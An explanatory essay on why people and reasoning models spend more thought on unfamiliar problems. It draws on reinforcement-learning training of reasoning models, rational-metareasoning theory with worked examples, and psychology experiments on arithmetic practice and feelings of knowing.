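# Thinking time on unfamiliar problems in people and reasoning models

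## What it means to think longer about an unfamiliar problem

Thinking time is the time or computation a solver uses between meeting a problem and answering it. People tend to think longer about unfamiliar kinds of problems. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate text before they answer, also vary widely in how long they think. They may write a paragraph or two for one question and dozens of pages for another. This text is called the reasoning trace, and the cause of a longer trace is not obvious. A model might write more because the problem is new to it, is hard, or only looks hard. A person might slow down for any of the same reasons. Both cases involve metareasoning, which means deciding whether, how and how long to think about a problem.

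A well-known puzzle helps distinguish the possibilities. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For one colour to take over, the other two counts must both reach zero, so they must differ by a multiple of three at the start. The starting counts differ by 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of three.

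If the 13 becomes a 15, the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off, all thirty turn maroon, and the answer is yes. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 such pairs of puzzles by editing famous ones until the answer became obvious. For some they also wrote a version in a new setting. The new version of the chameleon puzzle has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two clubs meet, both switch to the third. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off in the same way, but nobody would recognise the puzzle as the one about chameleons.

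### How a reasoning model learns to write before it answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek turned an ordinary language model into DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model. The template around each training question told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program then checked the final answers, or ran the model's code against test cases, without grading the reasoning. It gave one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for keeping to the format.

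The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others in its group. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training then makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the rest less probable. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, then without the format reward the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The advantage doesn't depend on length, so a correct answer after 300 tokens gets the same +1.73 as one after 9,000.

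The responses still grew steadily longer during training, while the model's score on a US school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Presumably longer attempts were right more often, so the model learned to write longer ones. Partway through training, the engineers also doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and length and accuracy both jumped.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as a search. The solver moves from the problem *x* through intermediate states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, and stops at the first state *s*ₖ that passes a test, *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1. The number of steps *k* depends on the problem. A neural network has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it cannot take as many steps as an arbitrary problem might need, but it can keep going if it writes each state down and reads it back.

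Thinking can take longer on harder problems even when nobody estimates how hard they are. Someone looking for lost keys stops when they turn up, so the search takes longer when the keys are harder to find, even though the person never decided how long to look. A reasoning model's long trace may likewise show only that its search went on for a while.

The way training assigns credit can also affect length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains that GRPO, as developers commonly apply it, divides an attempt's advantage evenly among its tokens. In the example above, each token of the short correct answer gets about 0.006 and each token of the long one about 0.0002, which favours short correct answers. Wrong answers get a smaller penalty per token when they are longer, which favours long wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that high accuracy during training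 pushes responses to be shorter and low accuracy pushes them to be longer. The effect is modest in GRPO, where correct and wrong attempts roughly balance, and stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that weights whole responses. If the effect operates separately on each type of problem, a model could end up writing more on the types it used to fail, even if nothing in it detects novelty.

Some newer training does penalize length. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek now trains separate versions of a model for different modes of reasoning, each with its own length penalty and limit on text, and then merges them. The most thorough mode also gets a standing instruction to check every assumption. But each penalty applies to a whole mode, so the model still has to learn which problems benefit from more text. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticize training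 for rarely including any principle about how much thought a given problem should get. In their example, R1 averaged 1,197 tokens on a squaring question and 817 on a longer question that contained it. Researchers use "overthinking" for when a solver spends more thought than improves the answer, and "underthinking" for when it stops or drops a promising approach too early.

### Who sets the length in current products

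A reasoning model mostly decides for itself how long to think. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, its guide for Claude users, the model evaluates each request and determines whether to think and how much. A simple factual question may get no reasoning trace. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same behaviour as the default for Gemini models, and OpenAI gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for its models.

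Users can request more or less reasoning through an effort setting. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" through five intermediate levels to "max", but individual models support only some of these. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI recommends for most reasoning work, does not support "none". DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* lists low, high and max, with high as the default. Anthropic calls effort soft guidance and does not promise a token count at any level. Its users can also encourage the model to think by ending a message with "Please think hard before responding".

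There is also a cap on the total number of tokens in the trace and answer. A person who has two minutes for a problem will pace the work, but the cap doesn't make a model do the same. Google describes it as a hard cutoff that doesn't change how the model allocates its thinking, and OpenAI warns that a response may hit the limit before any visible answer appears. Anthropic no longer has users set a separate budget for thinking.

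All three American companies say their models adjust their thinking to the complexity of the problem or request, but none defines complexity. A model can estimate it only from the wording at first, and later from its own progress as well. Complexity therefore cannot quite mean the number of steps a problem needs, since a model cannot determine that number before solving the problem. Anthropic also says that thinking per request tends to shrink as a conversation gets longer, an influence unrelated to the problem itself.

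### Complexity, difficulty and two kinds of novelty

So the vocabulary needs to be stricter than the documentation. **Complexity** here means the fewest steps in which a problem can be solved, whoever solves it. Zhang and colleagues write it as

κ(*x*) = min { ℓ(τ) : *v*(*x*, τ) = 1 },

where τ is a sequence of elementary steps, ℓ(τ) is its length, and *v* is a check that returns 1 when τ is a valid solution of *x*. The definition is clean and mostly useless for measurement, because finding κ means ruling out every shorter solution.

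**Difficulty** is how often a given solver, or group of solvers, fails. The two often go together. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then κ steps all succeed with probability *p*^κ. Over 100 steps a solver with *p* = 0.99 gets the right answer 37% of the time, and one with *p* = 0.999 gets it 90% of the time. The problem is equally complex for both and far more difficult for the first. Malek and colleagues saw a gap of this kind when they asked models to count six different words in a long paragraph, a tedious job with no trick to it. With five tries at each task, OpenAI's o1 solved 95% of them and Google's smaller Gemma 3 solved 5%. (Both models date from 2024 and 2025.)

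Many problems are also hard without being very complex. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. They can't, because every domino covers one black square and one white, and the missing corners are the same colour. The proof takes only two sentences, but many people new to the puzzle never find it.

**Surface difficulty** is how hard a problem looks from its wording, length or format, before anyone tries to solve it. The altered chameleon puzzle is easier than it looks. Proving that *x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³ has no solution in positive whole numbers looks like a homework exercise but is hard.

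A problem has **true novelty** for a solver when it needs a method that the solver has not learned or practised. Novelty therefore depends on the solver's history. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type and another that has seen 10,000. The fourth question may require real search, while the 10,001st is closer to muscle memory. A person's relevant history is their schooling and practice, and a model's is its training distribution, meaning the range of problems it was trained on and how often each kind occurred. A truly novel problem can still be easy. An adult's first easy sudoku needs an unpractised method, but most people work it out in a few minutes.

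**Surface novelty** is unfamiliar wording, format or setting, regardless of the method the problem needs. For example, if *a* ⊛ *b* means the larger of *a* and *b*, finding 7 ⊛ 4 takes one step, even though the notation is new. Adding two thirty-digit numbers uses only steps a schoolchild has seen, but there are thirty columns to work through.

### Familiar look against known method

A problem can have surface novelty, true novelty, both or neither. The table shows how long two imaginary solvers would think about each of these four kinds of problem. One solver's thinking time depends only on whether it has the method, and the other's depends only on whether the problem looks familiar.

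| How it looks | Method | Example | Solver that tracks true novelty | Solver that tracks appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Known | A standard quadratic equation, for someone who has done dozens | Short | Short |
| Unfamiliar | Known | The football fans; 7 ⊛ 4 | Short, once it sees through the wording | Long |
| Familiar | Not learned | *x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³, for a student who has practised *x*² + *y*² = *z*² | Long | Short |
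| Unfamiliar | Not learned | The cut chessboard, for someone new to such puzzles | Long | Long |

The predictions assume that the problems are equally complex. These examples are not, because a long addition takes any solver longer than a short one. When complexity is held fixed, the predictions for the two solvers differ only in the two middle rows. Either solver will think longer about strange, hard problems than about familiar exercises, so an experiment that compares these can't distinguish the solvers.

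The altered chameleon puzzle strictly belongs in the first row, as a familiar-looking problem with a known method, since everyone knows how to pair off two equal groups. But its wording brings to mind a different method. A solver that tracks true novelty would answer quickly and correctly. A solver that tracks appearance could give either a short or a long wrong answer. It would give the remembered "no" at once if it goes by familiarity, or work through a long proof if it goes by how hard the puzzle looks.

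Signs of this appear in what models write. Malek and colleagues found that models given the easy versions often reused steps from the harder originals, and that every model did better once the setting changed. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes a variant of Fibonacci's rabbit problem in which the first pair is permanently infertile. An ordinary language model answered that the population stays constant. The reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

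People do not seem to make the same mistake as readily. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), models did better on genuine riddles than on plain questions in the form of riddles, because they looked for an inventive answer to both, while people did better on the plain questions. The models were relying on appearance, though that could be reasonable if nearly everything that looked like a riddle in training was one. These results cover which method a solver picks and whether it succeeds, but not how long it thinks.

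### Seconds and tokens

For people, the usual measure is response time, from seeing a problem to answering it, which includes time spent reading. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of inferring explanations from clues, item length correlated with response time at *r* = 0.669, enough to account for about 45% of the variation. The researchers therefore removed the effect of prompt length from both the human times and the model counts before comparing them, because longer questions could otherwise make the two agree for reasons that have little to do with thinking.

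For models, the measure is the number of reasoning tokens, ideally averaged over several runs because the same model writes a different amount each time. Zhang and colleagues define a model's reasoning compute on a problem as this expected count. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist Andrea Gregor de Varda timed people to the millisecond but counted the models' tokens rather than timing them, because a model's speed depends more on the hardware than on the effort a problem takes. Researchers can get the count even where the text is hidden, as it is at OpenAI, though how faithfully the tokens record the underlying computation is in dispute. They also have to keep the effort setting fixed, and if a run hits its token cap, the count doesn't show how much more the model would have written.

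Seconds of human thought can't be converted into tokens written by a model, so it makes no sense to ask whether 2,500 tokens is more thought than a minute. The two can still be compared across problems, by checking whether the problems that take a person longer also take a model more tokens. If a person takes 10, 20 and 60 seconds over three problems and a model writes 300, 700 and 2,500 tokens, the order is the same and the increases are roughly proportional. A second model that writes twice as many tokens on every problem matches the person just as well.

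## Theory: when further thought is worth its cost

A person and a model could slow down on the same problems without either benefiting. Rational metareasoning is a theory of when further thought is worth the time it takes. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it for programs that had to act under time pressure, and set it out at length in a 1991 book, *Do the Right Thing*. They treated each step of thought as an action that takes time and can help only by improving the decision that follows.

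Psychologists have since adopted the theory to explain how people think. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum argued in 2015 that research on brains, minds and machines was converging on the same idea, which they called computational rationality. Lieder and Griffiths's *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) turned it into a general method for explaining how minds work. They call it resource rationality, the view that minds make the best use of limited time and computing power. Callaway and colleagues applied the theory to human planning in 2022.

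Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, explain that the theory predicts only that people's behaviour approximates the result of weighing benefits against costs. People don't have to calculate either, and a quite crude rule of thumb might produce this behaviour.

### The value of a computation

Take an agent that has to choose an action and has some beliefs *b* about how good each one would be. If it acts now, the best it can do is take the action with the highest expected utility. If it first performs a computation *c*, such as imagining where one action would lead, its beliefs will change to some *b*′. It can't know in advance which *b*′ it will reach, or it would have no need to think, but it may know how probable each one is. The **value of computation** is then

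VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[ maxₐ E(*U*(*a*) | *b*′) ] − maxₐ E(*U*(*a*) | *b*) − cost(*c*).

The first term is the utility the agent can expect if it thinks and then takes whichever action looks best. Its outer E averages over the revised beliefs that the computation might produce. The second term is the utility the agent can expect if it acts at once. The third is the utility it gives up by thinking.

When a problem has one correct answer, the actions are the candidate answers. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the first two terms reduce to the expected increase in the chance of being right. For example, a student might be 60% sure of an answer and expect to be 90% sure after checking, either of that answer or of a different one. The check would then gain the student 0.3, not counting the time it takes.

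Leaving aside the time and effort it takes, thought can't make the expected result worse, because the agent can always think and then do what it was going to do anyway. But it can easily fail to improve the result. Suppose a driver knows that one route home is at least 20 minutes shorter than the other. Working out whether the difference is 20 minutes or 30 has no value for the decision, which is the same either way. Liu (1999) lists this as one of two kinds of pointless computation in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book. The other is computation that could improve the choice but takes more time than the improvement is worth.

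An ideal agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its beliefs and repeats. It stops and acts once no computation has positive value (*Learning to select computations*, 2017). *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same framework to language models.

### An example with two options

Suppose option A is certain to be worth 10. The agent's belief about the value of option B is a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation *s*. Thinking reveals exactly what B is worth but subtracts 0.5 from the value of whichever option the agent chooses.

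Without thinking, the agent takes A and gets 10. If it thinks, it switches to B when B turns out to be worth more than 10, and otherwise takes A as before. So thought pays only in the cases where B beats A, and it pays the amount by which B beats A. Averaged over the whole distribution, the gain is

*s*·φ(2/*s*) − 2·(1 − Φ(2/*s*)),

where 2 is the gap between the options, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the curve's area to the left of that point.

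| *s* | Chance that B beats A | Expected gain from thinking | Gain minus the cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.79 | +0.29 |

A small *s* describes a familiar option and a large *s* an unfamiliar one. With *s* = 1, B would have to be two standard deviations better than expected to change the decision, so the agent should take A without further thought. With *s* = 4, B is better than A 31% of the time, by an average of 2.56 in those cases. This gives the 0.79, and the agent should think. Thinking becomes worthwhile when *s* is a little over 3.1. The average estimate of B stays at 8, so this change is due to unfamiliarity alone.

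That result rests on the generous assumption that thinking settles the question. If *s* stays at 4 but thinking shifts the agent's estimate of B by a standard deviation of only 1, the estimate after thinking has the same spread around 8 as B had in the first row of the table, so the gain falls back to 0.01. The agent also remains nearly as uncertain as before, with a standard deviation of √(16 − 1), or about 3.87. The gain depends on how far thinking is likely to move the estimate, and *s* only sets an upper limit on that.

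For example, someone who reads Spanish can work out most of an Italian restaurant menu, and a minute of thought may well change what they order. They would be more uncertain about a Hungarian menu, but thinking longer wouldn't help, so they should ask the waiter or point at something.

The same calculation applies to asking an expert or trying an option. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) traces the theory to earlier work on the economic value of outside information, and treats thinking as a way of producing information internally. In the example, if an expert could tell the agent exactly what B is worth, the answer would be worth 0.79 to the agent, however little its own thinking would achieve. The agent could also find out by trying B. If one try reveals B's worth, the agent gives up 2 on average by making it, because B is expected to be worth 2 less than A. Knowing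 B's worth then adds 0.79 to each later choice, so the try is worthwhile if at least three more such choices follow.

Novelty and difficulty justify longer thought only when thought can reduce the uncertainty. Wang (2026) points out in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* that a hard problem can be a reason to keep going, withdraw or change approach, depending on how much progress the solver expects. A student who meets *x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³ for the first time may gain little from a second hour on it, so giving up quickly doesn't show that the student failed to notice the problem was new.

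### What thinking costs

The example assumed a cost of 0.5 without justifying it. For people, the cost of thinking is usually taken to be the opportunity cost of time, which is what they could have earned by spending that time elsewhere. If the agent earns 3 points a minute on average, it gives up 0.5 points by thinking for ten seconds. If it earns 6 points a minute, it gives up 1 point, which is more than the 0.79 it would gain from thinking with *s* = 4. The agent with the higher earning rate should therefore act at once, even on the unfamiliar option.

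Russek and colleagues note that theories of foraging, planning and social media use all value time by the average reward rate in this way. They warn that this value is only correct for an agent trying to maximize its reward per unit of time. A chess player is instead trying to checkmate the opponent before the clock runs out, and a minute is presumably worth far more when little time is left than at the start of the game.

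A reasoning model has no other use for its time, so any preference it has for using fewer tokens must come from training. DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero ignored length, so extra tokens carried no penalty. An agent that had learned this reward perfectly would have no reason to stop before the length limit while more text had any chance of improving its answer. GRPO's usual way of dividing credit adds a kind of hidden penalty on tokens, but it isn't tied to whether the extra text helped. An explicit length penalty comes closer to what the theory requires. An effort setting could also be read as a penalty on thought that grows as the setting is lowered.

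### Habit, planning and practice

People often act with little deliberation because they have done the same thing before. Neuroscientists model this as a competition between two ways of valuing an action. Habit relies on a running estimate of how well the action has turned out, which is quick to look up but slow to adjust. Planning works out the consequences from what the agent knows about its surroundings. This takes longer, but it can use a new fact immediately.

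The classic evidence comes from rats that have learned to press a lever for food. After moderate training, a rat presses less once experimenters have made it dislike that food, for instance by making it ill after it eats some. After much longer training, a rat often keeps pressing. The moderately trained rat seems to use its knowledge of what the lever delivers, while the rat with longer training seems to rely on a stored value that hasn't been updated.

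Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain follows either the habitual estimate or the one from planning, whichever is less uncertain. Early in training, the habitual estimate is based on only a few outcomes. Planning makes better use of the same limited experience, so the brain relies on planning. With practice, the habitual estimate becomes more certain, and the brain eventually relies on habit instead, because planning still produces errors when it has to compute a long chain of imagined consequences.

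Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) also accounted for the value of time. Their agent starts with habitual values and its uncertainty about them. It estimates how much it would gain by knowing the true values, and plans only if that gain exceeds the average reward rate multiplied by the time planning takes. The two-option example works the same way, including the assumption that thinking reveals B's value exactly. If practice reduces *s* from 4 to 2, the gain drops from 0.79 to 0.17. The agent is still uncertain about B's value, but it stops planning because the gain is now less than the 0.5 in reward it would lose by taking the time.

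Practice should therefore shorten deliberation, because a practised solver has less left to find out. But a practised solver also carries out each step faster and tries fewer approaches that fail, which would shorten response times even if the solver never decided how long to think. So although the theory predicts that response times will fall with practice, such a fall is weak evidence for its particular explanation.

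These models also leave out most of what makes a problem truly new. Their agents are uncertain about the value of actions, but they always have a working planner and only have to decide whether to run it. Someone who meets the cut chessboard for the first time has no habit to fall back on and no procedure that would produce the proof given enough time. Russek and colleagues add that researchers have mostly used simple learning tasks to test models of when to plan, and that the relation of these tasks to planning is disputed.

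The uncertainty of a habitual response can also be misleadingly low, because it reflects past results in situations that looked the same. A changed problem in familiar wording, like the altered chameleon puzzle, might therefore never trigger planning.

### The cost of deciding how long to think

To apply the formula exactly, an agent has to know which beliefs a computation might lead to and how probable each one is. Finding that out also takes computation, and the agent would then have to decide whether that computation was worthwhile, and so on. The task is hard even without this regress. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) states that choosing the best computations is always harder than the underlying problem. An agent that tried to work out exactly how long to think would therefore spend longer on that than on the problem itself.

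One shortcut, called the single-step assumption, is to value each step of thought as if it were the last before acting. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald describe a program for the board game Othello that uses this assumption. The program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, but they also show that the assumption doesn't hold in general.

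An agent that looks only one step ahead can think too little, as the two-option example shows. Suppose that finding out exactly what B is worth takes 16 steps, each of which independently shifts the estimate by a standard deviation of 1 and costs 0.03. All 16 steps together cost 0.48 and have an expected gain of 0.79, so the agent should take them. But the first step alone has an expected gain of about 0.01, which is less than 0.03, so an agent that considers only that step never starts. It will underthink every problem where the early steps don't change the decision by themselves, which is usually the case with a proof or a long calculation.

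The full definition avoids this by including the value of continuing optimally after the first step, but the agent then has to consider whole sequences of steps. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* lists the 2022 study by Callaway and colleagues among the studies that computational limits have restricted to small problems.

People may get round the difficulty by relying on experience. In a 2017 model of how people select strategies, Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people learn to predict how well a strategy will do, and how long it will take, from features of the problem that are easy to see. Someone who sorts lists by hand can tell at a glance how long a list is and how jumbled it looks. After enough lists, they know that a systematic method repays the trouble on long, jumbled ones, and that a few quick swaps will do for short ones that are nearly in order. In the simplest version,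 the predicted gain from a strategy is a weighted sum,

predicted gain = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …,

where each *f* is a feature of the problem and each *w* is a weight learned from earlier problems. This takes almost no time to compute, which stops the regress.

The weights come from old problems, so the prediction is least reliable on new ones. Suppose a student has learned to spend about twenty seconds on each line of a question. A six-line question gets two minutes, which is a waste if five of the lines are padding. The problem about *x*³ + *y*³ = *z*³ fits on one line, so it gets only twenty seconds. Still, going by surface difficulty can be sensible, since the rule may have worked very well on every exam so far.

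Once a solver has started, it can judge whether to continue by its progress, which is better evidence than how the problem looks. Suppose again that *s* = 4, and that thinking is equally likely to reveal B exactly or to reveal nothing. Committing to all the thinking in advance, at a cost of 0.5, is not worthwhile, because the expected gain is only 0.40. But suppose the first tenth of the thinking, at a cost of 0.05, shows which case applies. Half the time, the solver stops there. The other half, it continues at a further cost of 0.45 and gains 0.79. Its average net gain is 0.12.

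It can be reasonable to think a little longer about almost any unfamiliar problem to see whether thinking helps, and to think much longer only when it does. An average thinking time would mix attempts abandoned quickly with long efforts. Psychologists have also studied feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right, as low-effort signals of when to keep thinking and when to stop.

### Resource rationality and its critics

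If nobody can work out the best length of time to think about each problem, a theory of rational thinking has to ask for something less. Lieder and Griffiths apply the standard to the rules that a mind uses, and not to its single decisions. Out of all the heuristics *h* that a given brain can execute, the resource-rational one is

*h*\* = argmaxₕ { E[*u*(result)] − E[cost] },

that is, the one with the best average result after subtracting the cost of using it. People never have to solve this equation. Evolution, development and learning are supposed to have solved it for them already, at least roughly and for the environments they are adapted to. A good rule on average will still make mistakes on particular problems, so even a resource-rational mind will sometimes act on impulse and sometimes overthink.

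One obvious worry is that researchers could use the theory to explain any behavior by adjusting the penalty it places on thinking. They could explain long thought by a small penalty and immediate action by a large one. Several commentaries published alongside Lieder and Griffiths' article raise versions of this worry. Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that researchers assume one kind of constraint for memory, another for attention and another for decisions, which invites "just-so" stories. Ma and Woodford list many ways to formalize the penalty, some of which lead to different predictions. Dimov thinks that many successful applications hardly depend on the mind's actual limits, because progress in measuring those limits has been so slow.

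Davis and Marcus are more critical, arguing that the claim that thinking is optimal given whatever limits the brain happens to have is, in the extreme, empty, and that even more definite versions don't match ordinary life. People drive drunk, and parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords. Most people can also remember being too impatient to think and suffering serious consequences they could have foreseen.

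Lieder and Griffiths reply that they assume optimality to generate precise hypotheses, which they then test, rather than to prove that people are rational. They agree that people may be far from rational in some situations, but argue that a handful of bad decisions can't refute a claim about averages. In response to the objection that researchers can choose costs freely, they require researchers to base any assumed constraint on evidence or test it, though they grant that there is still no principled method for identifying constraints.

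This reply depends on measuring the constraints independently. In Lieder and Griffiths' procedure, a researcher whose predictions fail revises the assumed constraints. That is normal scientific practice, but it becomes curve-fitting if no independent evidence determines what the constraints are. Russek and colleagues say that most existing work assumes the cost of computation rather than measuring it. This is partly why they studied chess, where the clock makes the cost of time measurable.

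In the two-option example, suppose an agent stops to think when *s* = 2 but acts at once when *s* = 4. If thinking would have revealed B exactly, the gain from it would be 0.17 in the first case and 0.79 in the second. The agent's choice to think in the first case implies that its cost of thinking is below 0.17, so it should have thought in the second case too. A single cost can still explain both choices if thinking would have revealed little in the second case. To test the theory, an experimenter therefore needs to know both the cost of thinking and how much thinking would have changed the agent's estimate.

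Experiments on simple perception come close to providing both the value of time and the benefit of further thought. People watch a cloud of moving dots, judge whether more of them are going left or right, and try to earn as many points per second as they can. The scoring sets the value of time, and a standard model of how evidence builds up predicts how much more watching would help. The theory therefore gives a definite point at which to stop, which can be compared with when people do stop. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people gather evidence for somewhat longer than would earn them the most points.

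## Laboratory experiments: what makes people slow down

The dot task is the same from the first trial to the last, so it can't show whether novelty makes people think longer. Psychologists mostly studied that question with arithmetic, because they could make an unfamiliar sum familiar in an afternoon by repeating it.

### From counting to remembering

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, tracked response times over long practice on sums in which adding 5 to a letter means moving five places along the alphabet. To check whether E + 5 = K, most people count F, G, H, I, J and answer no. At first, each letter counted takes 400 to 500 milliseconds, on top of about a second for everything else.

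Each person practised 80 sums made from ten letters and saw each one 72 times over 12 sessions. For true sums that added 2, Logan's fitted curve falls from 2.4 seconds at the first presentation to 1.4 at the tenth and 0.9 at the last. By the twelfth session, people took hardly any longer to add 5 than to add 2, which suggests they had stopped counting and were remembering the answers.

In a thirteenth session, those who had trained on sums with the letters A to J switched to K to T, and vice versa. They slowed down substantially, and each count again took about 400 milliseconds.

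That comes close to varying novelty alone. L + 3 = O takes as many counts as C + 3 = F and has the same format, and the new letters can't simply have been harder, because people switched in both directions. But the new sums were not truly novel, because everyone already knew how to count through the alphabet and lacked only a stored answer. They took longer because counting takes longer than remembering, whether or not they noticed that the letters were new.

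Logan explains the speed-up as a race. Each encounter with a sum leaves its own trace in memory. When the sum comes up again, all its traces race against each other and against counting, and the person answers with whatever finishes first. Suppose a single trace takes four seconds on average to come back, with exponentially distributed times. The fastest of *N* traces then takes 4/*N* seconds on average, which is two seconds for two traces and 0.4 for ten. More generally, the theory predicts

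response time = *a* + *b*·*N*^(−*c*),

where *a* is the fastest possible response, *b* is how much there is to gain from practice, and *c* is how quickly the gain comes. The exponential example has *c* = 1, while Logan's alphabet sums gave values of about 0.24 to 0.33. The theory also predicts that the spread of response times will shrink with the same exponent as the average, and for most of the sums it roughly did.

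As in the search for lost keys, nobody in such a race decides how long to think.

People's times on the sums that added 5 dropped abruptly after about 24 presentations, and several people said they had set out to memorize these sums because they were the hardest. Logan, trying out the experiment, remembered G + 5 = L as his own initials. They chose to put in effort early on the sums where it would save the most counting later.

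Other psychologists doubt parts of this account. In 1997 Rickard trained people on similar made-up arithmetic and found that they had switched entirely to memory by about the sixtieth exposure to each problem. No single curve of Logan's kind fitted all the times, but separate curves fitted the trials on which people calculated and those on which they remembered. Rickard proposed instead that people use one strategy at a time. Catherine Thevenot has argued that even very fast answers to small sums can come from rapid counting. In *Do production and verification tasks in arithmetic*, Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot gave 17 adults 12 sessions of the alphabet task, but asked them to produce the missing letter instead of checking one.

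Schooling seems to have the same effect as Logan's training. Barrouillet and Fayol (1998), in *From algorithmic computing to direct retrieval*, asked second-graders and twelfth-graders to add and subtract small amounts, starting from either a number or a letter. The older students had ten years of practice with numbers but not with letters. They remembered the answers for numbers but still worked them out for letters, although the steps are the same.

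### Familiar numbers with an unknown answer

If people use one strategy at a time, they need a quick way to choose between searching memory for the answer and calculating it. The psychologist Lynne Reder proposed that they choose by how familiar the problem looks. If they instead always searched memory first and calculated only when that failed, they would waste a search on every new problem.

Reder and Frank Ritter tested this idea in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992). People saw a two-digit sum and had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. The deadline was meant to be too short for anyone to find the answer. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to retrieve, and 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. A correct retrieval earned much more than a correct calculation. People saw some sums repeatedly until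 they knew the answers.

Then some familiar pairs of numbers appeared with a different operator. Someone who had practised 23 + 27, for instance, might now see 23 × 27. The numbers were just as familiar, but the person had never worked out this answer and so couldn't remember it. People still chose to retrieve as often as they did for the original sums, although checking memory for the answer would have led them to calculate. When the experimenters varied exposure to whole problems and to their parts separately, exposure to the parts predicted the choice better than knowledge of the answer did.

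The 850-millisecond deadline limits what this experiment shows. In that time a person might take in two familiar numbers and miss the sign between them, but someone with a minute would presumably notice it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the first cue people use than of how long they would think without a deadline. Earlier work by Reder does suggest that quickly choosing a strategy is a normal part of answering, because people who simply answered questions took as long as other people took to choose a strategy and then answer.

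The rewards also encouraged guessing. In a follow-up with the same deadlines, *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997), Schunn, Reder and colleagues gave 50 points for a correct retrieval and 5 for a correct calculation. People got about 90% of their multiplications right when they calculated, so calculating was worth about 4.5 points on average. Choosing to retrieve was worth more whenever the chance of remembering the answer in time was above 9%. Without such a lopsided reward, people would have calculated everything. They may therefore have chosen to retrieve without feeling sure of the answer, though they still chose to calculate more than 60% of the time.

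### Do people mistake one sum for another?

Schunn and colleagues were more worried about a different explanation. Someone who sees 23 × 27 might mistake it for 23 + 27, start to remember "50", and choose to retrieve for that reason. The choice would then still depend on remembering an answer, even if it was the wrong one.

To rule this out, they made some problems familiar without letting people learn the answers. A quarter of the 252 trials used these problems. On five of every seven of those trials, people chose between retrieving and calculating, then the screen went blank and the next problem appeared. Half of the problems were multiplications, and the other half used an invented operation called "sharp", written #. Calculating 52 # 34 means adding the tens digits (5 + 3 = 8) and the units digits (2 + 4 = 6), multiplying the two sums together and then by three (8 × 6 × 3 = 144), and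 keeping the last two digits, 44.

Twenty-five people took part, and the analysis covered 20 of them. They knew the answers to interrupted problems about 10% of the time, compared with 26% for ordinary problems. But the more time they had spent looking at an interrupted problem, the more often they chose to retrieve the answer rather than calculate it. For a given amount of exposure, they chose retrieval as often as they did for ordinary problems. If the first glimpse of an answer had guided their choices, they should have kept choosing to calculate the interrupted ones.

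People typically took about 1.4 seconds to give a correct answer when they had chosen to retrieve it and more than seven seconds when they had chosen to calculate it. People who wrongly felt that they knew an answer could therefore skip most of the thinking time the problem needed, at least until they failed to remember it.

Schunn and colleagues also built a computer model in which numbers, operators and whole problems are linked points in memory. Every exposure strengthens a point, and the strength fades with time, quickly at first and then slowly:

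*B* = *c* · Σ *t*ᵢ^(−*d*),

where *t*ᵢ is the time since the *i*th exposure, and *c* and *d* are constants. Seeing 23 and 27 sends activation to the point for "23 + 27" even when the sign between them is ×. If that point becomes active enough, the model tries to retrieve. The check is cheap because it stops at the problem and never goes on to the answer. In a second experiment, people still relied on familiarity when they had seen the problems 24 hours earlier, so the effect doesn't need a fresh impression.

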